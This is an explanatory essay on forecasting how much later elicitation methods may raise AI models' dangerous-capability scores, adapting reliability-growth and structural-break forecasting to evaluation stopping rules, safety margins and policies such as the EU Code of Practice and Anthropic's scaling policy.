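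Larry Crow developed a method of this kind for the US Army in the early 1980s. Engineers first sort the observed failures by cause. For each cause they plan to repair, they estimate a fix effectiveness factor, d, which is the fraction of those failures that the repair will prevent. ReliaWiki's *Crow Extended*, from an online reliability engineering reference, describes how analysts then use these engineering judgments to adjust the failures counted in the test. If all the repairs come at the end, the projected failure rate is

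N0/T + Σ(1 − di)Ni/T + d̄·h(T).

Here T is the length of the test and N0 is the number of failures from causes with no planned repair. Ni is the number from the i-th cause with a planned repair, di is that repair's effectiveness, and d̄ is the average effectiveness. h(T) is the rate at which new repairable causes are appearing when the test ends.

Suppose a system fails 20 times in 100 hours. Four failures have causes that the engineers won't fix, and the other 16 come from six causes with planned repairs, each 80 percent effective. The first two terms give 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.16 = 0.072 failures an hour.

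That is too optimistic, because a cause is listed only if it produced a failure during the test. The observed failure rates of the listed causes are therefore too high on average, and the excess equals the failure rate of the causes that haven't appeared yet. Crow estimates that rate by fitting a power-law curve to the first appearances and taking its slope at the end of the test. With six causes by hour 100 and an exponent of 0.5, the slope is 6 × 0.5/100, or 0.03 failures an hour. Subtracting this excess leaves 0.13 failures an hour for the listed causes, which the repairs reduce to 0.026. Adding 0.03 for the unseen causes and 0.04 for the causes that nobody will repair gives 0.096 failures an hour, which matches the formula's result. The average time between failures rises from 5 hours to about 10, whereas the first two terms alone imply 14.

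The following use of Crow's method for elicitation is derived from the method rather than taken from a published application. Suppose evaluators have solved 95 of a benchmark's 200 tasks. They read the failed attempts and find that 30 of the other 105 tasks needed a browser, 25 failed because the agent lost information from earlier in the task, and 50 have no obvious remedy. If they expect a browser to fix 60 percent of the first group and better memory to fix 40 percent of the second, they can forecast 28 more solved tasks (18 + 10). They don't need h(T) because they have a complete list of the tasks.

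The effectiveness factors are the weak point, because a task that the agent failed for lack of a browser may have a second obstacle that nobody will see until the agent has a browser.

Evaluators can often test the new method on a sample instead of guessing. If they draw 30 of the 105 unsolved tasks at random and a new scaffold solves 12, the best forecast is that it would solve 42 of the 105, with a 95 percent range of roughly 26 to 58. If it solves none of the 30, they can be fairly confident that it would solve no more than eight of the 105. Both forecasts apply only to the same model and the same budget per task.

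The small sample is much more informative than the old curve because it comes from after the jump. It has to be random, since a scaffold's developers could easily pick 30 tasks that suit it. Evaluators who plan to adopt several methods together should also test them together, because the gains can overlap, as the gains from notes and retained reasoning did on ARC-AGI-3.

The projection leaves out methods that nobody has thought of yet. Crow's method has a similar limit. ReliaWiki notes that delayed repairs can generally reduce only the part of the failure rate that testers have already seen.

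### Borrowing from a similar project

Sometimes evaluators can't try a method themselves but know what it did elsewhere. Zhao and colleagues propose a way to use this kind of information in a change-point model. They start from Hoang Pham's environmental factor, a constant that compares the detection rate in testing with the rate in the field. They apply the same idea to the periods before and after a change-point and let the ratio vary with time:

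k(t) = b_before(t)/b_after(t).

They suggest calculating this environmental function from an earlier version of the software or a similar project. A team would estimate its own detection rate before the change and divide it by k to forecast the rate afterwards. If a new tool raised an earlier project's detection rate from 0.04 to 0.08 a day, k is 0.5, and a team whose rate is now 0.05 would forecast 0.10.

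This would address one of the deficiencies that National Academies' *Reliability Growth* (2015) lists for software growth models, that they ignore environmental factors. The report judges these models to have "at best, limited use" for predicting future reliability.

However, Zhao and colleagues never test the proposal. They have records from two projects but don't use either one to predict the other. Instead, they estimate the environmental function from the same record they want to explain.

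Their illustration also uses data that a team wouldn't have at the change-point. To get the detection rate after the change, they divide each week's new faults by the number still hidden. They calculate that number from an estimate of the total, which comes from fitting a Goel-Okumoto curve to the whole record, including the weeks after τ.

This step can produce a trend by itself. In the baseline example, testers on day 60 are finding 0.25 faults a day with five left, so the detection rate is 0.05. If the analyst had estimated a total of 96 faults instead of 100, only one would seem to be left, and the estimated rate would be 0.25. A small underestimate of the total can therefore make the detection rate seem to rise sharply near the end of testing. Zhao and colleagues find that the rate rises after the change, and they attribute this to better use of testing strategies and tools. That may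 be right, but part of the rise could come from the calculation.

The paper describes the trend with a declining exponential, k(t) = C·exp(−gt), and fits C and g to each project by least squares along with the other parameters. In its week-by-week prediction test, only forecasts made after the change-point τ can use any data from the new conditions. The paper doesn't explain how C and g were chosen for forecasts made at or before τ, when there were no data to estimate them from. So the evaluation doesn't show whether a team at the change-point could have forecast the new detection rate.

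Their published estimates allow a rough test of borrowing, which they don't carry out. In the database project, C is 15.3 and g is practically zero, so the ratio stays at 15.3. In the command-and-control project, C is 13.5 and g is 0.27 a week. Counting time from the change-point, which the published fit seems to require, the ratio falls from 13.5 to 0.4 over the remaining 13 weeks. Applying the database ratio to the command-and-control project would have given a close estimate at first, but would have underestimated the final detection rate almost 40-fold. This is a harsh test, since nobody claims that the two projects are similar, but it shows how much the forecast depends on choosing a good comparison.

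Choosing one for AI models is also hard. On CORE-Bench Hard, switching to Claude Code changed the scores of three earlier Claude models by +18, +14 and −9 points. An analyst who averaged these effects would have forecast a gain of about 8 points for Opus 4.5, but it gained 36, even though all four models come from the same company and the scaffold and benchmark were the same. The usual 95 percent prediction range from three such results extends about 72 points either side of the forecast, so it excludes almost no outcomes.

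The environmental function can transfer only a change in the detection rate, which is not enough if the new method makes new tasks solvable. An analyst would then have to borrow a second ratio for the total, but the jump in an earlier project's total depends on how many of its tasks needed the new tool.

### Treating past breaks as a sample

Ruggeri and Sivaganesan's Bayesian methods locate changes in existing data. To forecast, an analyst also needs to assume how often new breaks arrive and how they change the parameters. Economists have studied forecasts that allow for future breaks, using much longer data series than those in AI.

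Pesaran, Pettenuzzo and Timmermann (2004), in *Forecasting Time Series Subject to Multiple Structural Breaks*, use a hierarchical model. Each regime, or stretch between breaks, has its own parameters, modeled as random draws from a common distribution. The data from all the regimes determine the center and spread of that distribution. The more the past regimes differed, the larger the spread and the more uncertain the forecast for the next regime.

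The forecast then combines several possible futures, weighting each by its estimated probability. In one, no break occurs and the latest parameters still apply. In the others, a break occurs at some date and the model draws new parameters from the common distribution. Futures with a break get more weight in longer forecasts because a break is more likely over a longer period.

They applied this to the interest rate on three-month US Treasury bills. The monthly data from 1947 to 1997 supported a model with six breaks, which they used to forecast each month from 1998 to 2002. Its typical error was 1.36 percentage points, compared with 2.06 for a model fitted to the whole record without breaks and 2.00 for one fitted to the last five years. In 2001 and 2002, the actual rate was in the outer tails of the no-break forecast two-thirds of the time, but never in those of the forecast that allowed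 for breaks.

This is a large improvement, but all 60 forecasts start from December 1997, so they amount to little more than one test. The averages of the common distribution imply a long-run interest rate of around 3.4 percent, while the actual rate at the end of 1997 was a little above 5 percent. Allowing for a break therefore probably lowered the forecasts, and rates did fall. If rates had risen, the model might have done worse than the competing models.

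Koop and Potter (2004), in *Forecasting and Estimating Multiple Change-Point Models with an Unknown Number of Change Points*, instead assume that only the rates governing how long regimes last come from a common distribution. Each of the other parameters equals its value in the previous regime plus a random step. Koop and Potter argue that recent regimes should influence the next one most, which seems reasonable for AI models too.

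Koop and Potter found about 40 regimes in US economic growth between 1947 and 2004, where other researchers had often assumed two. But the estimated number of breaks depends heavily on the prior, even with more than 200 quarters of data. In slides from a later version of the work, *Estimation and Forecasting in Models with Multiple Breaks* (2006), they report between 12 and 78 regimes for economic growth under nine different priors, and between 87 and 191 for inflation.

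*The Contribution of Structural Break Models to Forecasting Macroeconomic Series* (Bauwens, Koop and colleagues, 2011) tests versions of both models, and several others, much more broadly, on 60 US economic series. For forecasts one quarter ahead, a model with breaks had the smallest typical error in 85 percent of the quarterly series, but the advantage was usually under 5 percent and the average difference wasn't statistically significant.

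Bauwens and colleagues also scored each forecast by the probability it had given to the actual outcome. By this measure, models without breaks did best in about 80 percent of the quarterly series and almost all the monthly ones. Many of these models used only the most recent few years of data. The average differences again weren't significant. Bauwens and colleagues think the models with breaks centered their forecasts in about the right place but got the width wrong.

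This is discouraging for forecasts of elicitation jumps, because an evaluator needs to know the width most of all. The test also had fairly good conditions, with decades of regular measurements.

### Three jumps in four years

A short list of past jumps provides little basis for a forecast. Suppose an analyst has followed one series of evaluations for four years and seen three jumps caused by new methods. The analyst assumes that jumps arrive independently at a constant but unknown rate.

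A common starting point is the Jeffreys prior, which weights each possible jump rate in proportion to one over its square root and is meant to add little information. With this prior, after three jumps in four years, the probability of at least one jump in the next year is 1 − (4/5)^3.5, or 54 percent.

That figure is an average over very different possible rates. The 95 percent range for the rate is 0.2 to 2 jumps a year, which puts the chance of a jump within a year anywhere from 19 to 86 percent. The figure also depends on when the four years began. If the analyst chose the start date because of the first jump, that jump shouldn't count, and the figure falls to 43 percent.

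The analyst also needs to forecast the size of the next jump. Suppose that size is the factor by which a method multiplies the odds of solving a task, since repeatedly multiplying the number of solved tasks would soon give more tasks than the benchmark contains. The natural logarithms of the three past factors have a mean of 0.7 and a standard deviation of 0.5. If the logarithms follow a normal distribution, the median forecast for the next factor is exp(0.7), or about 2.

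With only three jumps, both the mean and the standard deviation are very uncertain. The standard allowance for this replaces the normal distribution with Student's t, which has thicker tails. For n past jumps with standard deviation s, the 95th percentile of the next logarithm is

0.7 + t·s·√(1 + 1/n),

where t is the 95th percentile of Student's distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. For three jumps, t is 2.92, and the result corresponds to a factor of nearly 11. The table shows what the same mean and standard deviation would imply with more or fewer jumps.

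| Past jumps | Median factor | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.0 | 96 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 11 |
| 5 | 2.0 | 6.5 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 5.3 |
| Unlimited | 2.0 | 4.6 |

On the benchmark with 95 of 200 tasks solved, doubling the odds of solving a task would raise the count to about 129, and multiplying them by 11 would raise it to about 182. The two forecasts combined give about a one in three chance of a jump in the next year that at least doubles the odds.

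The lower tail shows that the model is crude, because it gives a 17 percent chance that the next jump will have a factor below 1, which would be a setback. The analyst could exclude such values, but three data points are too few to determine what shape the distribution should have instead.

### Are the jumps alike?

All of this assumes that the jumps are exchangeable, meaning that the analyst would make the same forecast if the past jumps had come in a different order and has no reason to expect the next one to be unlike the others. Three jumps are too few to test this assumption well. An analyst could hold back the last jump and try to predict it from the first two, but the forecast range would be so wide that almost any outcome would be consistent with it.

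The count of three also depends on the analyst's threshold for a jump. If a lower threshold gave six jumps in the same four years, the chance of another within a year would rise from 54 to 77 percent, and the typical jump would be smaller. Koop and Potter's results suggest that this problem isn't limited to short records.

Selection is a more serious problem, because small improvements are rarely announced. Suppose the log factors of all new methods have a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so that the typical method multiplies the odds by only 1.2. If only methods with a factor above 1.5 become well known, about a third of all methods do, and their typical factor is 2.1. Three famous jumps would then come from about nine methods, and an analyst who used those three to forecast the next method's effect would greatly overestimate it.

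The same list could still be used to forecast the next famous jump, if the threshold for fame stays the same. A laboratory about to try a particular scaffold needs the record of all scaffolds. An evaluator who wants to know whether anyone will find a big improvement next year can use the list of famous jumps, though the number of people looking also matters. If growing investment doubled the rate at which jumps arrive, the 54 percent chance in the example would become 76 percent.

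The jumps also depend on one another and on the models. Reasoning training built on chain-of-thought prompting. Once developers train a model to reason step by step, a prompt that asks it to do so probably adds much less than it used to, which would make the next jump from the same idea smaller. But an agent scaffold needs a model that can use tools and recover from mistakes, so a better model may gain more from it. It is hard to tell which effect will be larger for a method that doesn't exist yet.

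Koop and Potter's assumption that each regime starts from the last one allows for some of this, but it doesn't explain why the parameters change as they do. Pesaran and colleagues suggest letting the chance of a break depend on other measured variables. Xu and Perron (2018), in *Forecasting in the presence of in and out of sample breaks*, likewise add structure to a model of random shifts so that the shifts can be forecast. For elicitation, the variables might include the model's generation, its score before the new method and how much computing power it uses to answer. With three jumps, an analyst couldn't estimate the effect of even one of these variables with any confidence.

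Evaluators could build a better record by logging every method they try, including those that fail, along with the model, the budget and the results on a fixed set of tasks. This would remove much of the bias toward famous successes and provide many more than three cases. Evaluators could also compare one method across several models to measure how much its effect changes from one generation to the next.

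## When should elicitation stop if a better method may appear later?

Evaluators have to stop testing eventually, even if they know only that there is roughly a 54 percent chance of another jump within a year. Software testers have had a stopping rule since 1980, when Kazu Okumoto and Amrit Goel derived the release date that minimizes a project's expected cost. Their rule assumes that nobody will have a better method after release. The extension below, which allows for later jumps, is derived from their rule and doesn't come from a published source.

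### The cost rule

Suppose a day of testing costs c, and a fault that surfaces after release costs d more than one that testers find first. If the team stops on day T and every remaining fault eventually surfaces, the part of the expected cost that depends on T is

C(T) = cT + d(a − m(T)).

One more day of testing adds c to the cost and saves d for each fault found that day. Testing is worth continuing while the saving is larger, so the team should stop when the intensity has fallen to c/d. On the Goel-Okumoto curve the intensity is ab·exp(−bT), which gives

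T = ln(abd/c)/b.

If c is 5 and d is 20, the team should stop when the detection rate falls to 0.25 faults a day. In the baseline example, that happens on day 60, when testing has cost 300 and the five remaining faults are expected to cost another 100. Continuing to day 120 would cost 300 more and save only about 95.

The rule works because the intensity on this curve only falls. If a new method can raise it, the team may stop shortly before testing becomes worthwhile again.

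In elicitation, d is what a developer saves by learning of a capability before outsiders do, since it can then add a safeguard or restrict access, for example. Software teams can usually fix a fault once they find it, but a developer may have only a partial remedy for a dangerous capability. A partial remedy makes d smaller, so testing stops earlier under the rule.

### How a later jump changes the answer

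Some leftover faults may never surface. If only half do, and faults found in testing cost almost nothing to fix, each leftover fault costs 10 on average instead of 20. The team should then stop when it is finding 0.5 faults a day, which happens on day 46, with ten faults left.

Suppose outsiders later get a faster method that exposes all ten. If the team knows this will happen, it should count the full 20 for every leftover fault and test until day 60 after all. If the chance of this is 54 percent, a leftover fault surfaces with probability 0.5 + 0.54 × 0.5, or 0.77, and the best day to stop is day 55. So a possible rate shift is a reason to test longer with the old method, because that method can still find the same faults first.

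For a total shift, suppose instead that a new method has a 54 percent chance of putting 60 more faults within reach after release, and that all 60 surface if it does. At a loss of 20 per fault, the expected loss is 0.54 × 60 × 20, or 648.

| After release | Expected cost per leftover fault | Best day to stop | Faults left over | Expected loss from new faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All leftover faults surface | 20 | 60 | 5 | 0 |
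| Half of them surface | 10 | 46 | 10 | 0 |
| Half surface, and a faster method may expose the rest (54%) | 15.4 | 55 | 6.5 | 0 |
| A faster method is certain to expose them all | 20 | 60 | 5 | 0 |
| All surface, and a new method may add 60 more (54%) | 20 | 60 | 5 | 648 |

The last row has the same stopping day as the first because the old method can't find any of the 60 new faults. Another year of testing with it wouldn't reduce the expected loss of 648. That figure is very rough, because the 60 is an assumption and the chance of a jump could plausibly be from 19 to 86 percent, which puts the loss between 228 and 1,032. But even 228 is more than twice the expected loss from the five leftover faults.

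The same is true of a shift in the detection rate that starts near zero. If the old method's detection rate for each of the 60 faults is one in a million per day, another day of testing saves about 0.001 and costs 5.

Evaluators could instead delay release in the hope that the new method arrives first. Three jumps in four years suggest an average of about 0.9 a year, or a 0.24 percent chance per day. Catching the jump before release would save at most 1,200, so waiting a day is worth at most 2.9. That is less than the cost of a day's testing, and delaying a release usually has other costs too. Waiting would be worthwhile only if each new fault cost about 35 or more.

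### What evaluators can do about the new tasks

The most direct response is to look for the better method before outsiders find it. In the earlier example, a method that raises the total from 100 to 160 finds about 26 tasks in its first ten days. Finding them early saves about 510, and ten days of testing cost 50, so a candidate method is worth trying if it has at least a 10 percent chance of working this well. Ten more days with the old method would save about 39. The calculation leaves out the cost of building the new method and assumes that outsiders would otherwise find it fairly soon. Testing candidates also can't help with methods that nobody has thought of.

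In principle, a safety margin covers methods that appear later, because the developer adds it to the number of tasks a model has solved so far. Suppose a developer plans to restrict any model that can solve 150 of a benchmark's 200 tasks. With a margin of 60 tasks, the developer would treat a model that has solved 95 as having solved 155 and restrict it now. To set the margin, the developer must know roughly how large a jump a new method could cause. The margin will also lead the developer to restrict some models for which no jump ever comes.

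Another option is to put an expiry date on the result. If the three past jumps are representative, there is a 19 percent chance of a jump within three months and a 34 percent chance within six. To keep the chance below 10 percent, the result would have to expire after about six weeks. Setting the date requires an estimate of how often jumps come, but not of how large they are. The date is useful only if the developer can still act when it arrives. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can restrict the model later, but can't recall weights that people have already downloaded.

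If evaluators retest when a new method appears, they don't have to guess when it will arrive. If the new method in the example arrives after day 60, 65 tasks are within reach and evaluators initially find 3.25 a day. Under the cost rule, they should then test for another 51 days, which costs about 256 and finds about 60 tasks. That saves 1,200 if evaluators find all of them before outsiders do. This assumption is demanding for a public scaffold, which everyone gets on the same day.

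These responses partly make up for each other's gaps. A margin protects from when a new method appears until the retest ends, and an expiry date covers methods that the evaluators failed to notice. For an open-weight model, most of the protection has to come from the margin and from trying methods before release.

### The EU code of practice

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out how developers can show that they meet their obligations under the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter applies to models that pose systemic risks, such as helping people to build weapons or carry out large cyberattacks. Signing the code is voluntary, but the obligations under the Act are legally binding. The European Commission can enforce them from August 2, 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

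Signatories must use at least state-of-the-art elicitation, for example by adjusting scaffolds, tools, prompts, fine-tuning and the computing power a model uses to answer. Their elicitation must at least match what relevant misusers could do and how signatories expect people to use the model. This standard is demanding for existing methods, but it can't cover future ones.

The code covers future elicitation methods through the safety margin that developers apply when deciding whether a risk is acceptable. The margin must allow for possible capability improvements after the assessment and for under-elicitation, which means failing to draw out everything the model can do. The code requires the margin to be "appropriate" but gives no size or formula.

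The code also requires each developer to report the foreseeable conditions under which its argument that the risks are acceptable would no longer hold. One such condition could be the release of a public scaffold that solves 20 percent more of the developer's test tasks. If a listed condition occurs, the developer has to update its report.

Other grounds for an update include a material improvement in evaluation methods, and further training, new tools or more computing power that materially change what the model can do. If the developer makes the change itself, it has to finish a full reassessment before putting the changed model on the market. It also has to provide an update at least every six months for its most capable models.

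The most important exception to the six-month rule here is for a model whose capabilities, propensities and affordances haven't changed since the last report. It is unclear how this applies when an outsider writes a better scaffold for a model with the same weights. The scaffold probably counts as a change, since the code lists tools and computing power among the things that can change capabilities. But a developer that never tries the scaffold could honestly believe that nothing has changed.

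The code doesn't tie the length of testing to the rate of discovery. Samwald and colleagues suggest at least 20 business days, including design and analysis, for most evaluations. In the baseline example, testers are still finding 1.8 faults a day after 20 days, seven times the rate at which they should stop under the cost rule. Evaluators who treat the minimum as the normal length could therefore stop much too early.

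The number of attempts matters as much as the number of days spent on elicitation. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares eight developers' reported practices with the code's elicitation standard. One entry describes flexible token limits in cybersecurity tests and pass@5 results in tests related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. If a model solves a task once in a hundred tries, five attempts have only about a 5 percent chance of producing a success.

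### Developers' own frameworks

Most large AI developers have published a safety framework, a policy on how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 of these frameworks in December 2025 against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The table lists the criteria most relevant to later jumps.

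| Criterion | Best score | Weak scores |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation methods are comprehensive | OpenAI, 90% | Five developers at 0% |
| Developer commits to regular evaluations | Anthropic, 100% | Seven at 10% or below |
| Assessment allows for post-training improvements | Anthropic and Microsoft, 50% | Seven at 10% or below |
| Developer monitors outside changes that affect risk | Google DeepMind, 50% | Ten at 10% or below |

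The third row is the most relevant to later elicitation gains, because post-training improvements include fine-tuning and scaffolds. Microsoft earned its score by committing to re-evaluate models at least every six months to check for progress in these improvements. Anthropic earned the same score by taking widely available improvements into account when it judges what a model can do. The last row also matters because the outside changes it covers include the falling cost of elicitation, which can let more people draw out an old model's hidden capabilities.

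These scores measure companies' written commitments, which Stelling and colleagues note may not match actual practice. They also note that they assess whether a commitment is present, not how good it is. A company with a low score may retest its models regularly without having promised to.

Anthropic has since rewritten its policy. Under the version that took effect in October 2024, it planned a comprehensive assessment after either a fourfold increase in effective compute (which combines computing power with gains in efficiency) or six months of accumulated post-training improvements. The second condition limits how long Anthropic would rely on an elicitation method before reassessing.

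Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective July 8, 2026, instead commits the company to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers all publicly released Anthropic models, so the company reviews older models again. Between reports, Anthropic must publish a separate analysis if it releases a significantly more capable model, or if it decides that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds.

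Both of those triggers concern models. If someone wrote a scaffold that made an existing public model far more capable, the policy wouldn't clearly require anything until the next Risk Report, up to six months later, though Anthropic might well choose to act sooner. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an assessment by an AI governance research group, considers the reports valuable for transparency but notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting.

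### Does anyone know how large the margin should be?

The main objection to safety margins is that nobody has measured how large they need to be. Stelling and colleagues recommend them because dangerous capabilities could arise unexpectedly, which justifies having a margin but doesn't determine its size. The forecast from three past jumps doesn't narrow the range much. For a model that has solved 95 of 200 tasks, covering the median jump takes a margin of 34 tasks, and covering the 95th percentile takes 87. The smaller margin would be too small for half of the forecast jumps, while the larger would treat the model as if it could solve 182 of the 200 tasks.

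Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, called for a sixfold buffer between its models and each danger threshold. The company dropped this figure in October 2024, explaining in the policy's changelog that the science of evaluation isn't mature enough to confidently predict the right buffer size. The revised policy instead called for informal estimates of how further scaling and research would affect a model's results.

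Anthropic's online history of the policy (2026) includes the company's 2024 review of how well it had followed the original version. The company admitted that its evaluations in one area weren't explicitly designed to establish the buffer, and that some lacked basic techniques such as chain-of-thought prompting or choosing the best of several answers. These omissions could have been larger than the buffer, because Davidson and colleagues' rough estimate for chain-of-thought prompting alone was more than ninefold. The comparison is loose, since models were already starting to reason step by step without being asked.

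Anthropic replied that the risk was minimal because capabilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale, although Anthropic might need quantitative predictions in future. This argument is a reasonable defense of a margin for the next, larger model, but it is much weaker for elicitation, which can improve without any increase in scale.

In *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, an Anthropic employee who worked on the policy gave a better reply. The employee conceded that there had been significant under-elicitation but argued that the models were so far from the thresholds that this didn't matter. If a model is very far from a threshold, a developer doesn't need to know the exact margin.

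That argument gets weaker as models improve. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but added that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult". A developer in that position needs either a margin it can defend with numbers or safeguards that would be adequate even if the model had crossed the threshold.

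Having no margin means assuming that no later method will improve the result, so the lack of a measured basis isn't a good reason to omit the margin. The EU code says the margin should reflect the historical accuracy of similar assessments. Evaluators could measure this by comparing each past model's score at release with the best score anyone got from it over the following year. On CORE-Bench Hard, for example, Claude Opus 4.5 gained 36 points from a change of scaffold.

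Suppose evaluators have recorded n of these gaps and have no reason to expect the next one to be different in kind. Then the chance that the next gap is larger than all the earlier ones is at most 1/(n + 1), whatever the distribution of the gaps. A margin equal to the largest past gap would therefore fail at most 25 percent of the time with three past models, and at most 5 percent of the time with 19. Collecting 19 gaps would take a while, because each model needs a full year of follow-up, and people would have to keep trying new methods on models that newer models had already replaced.
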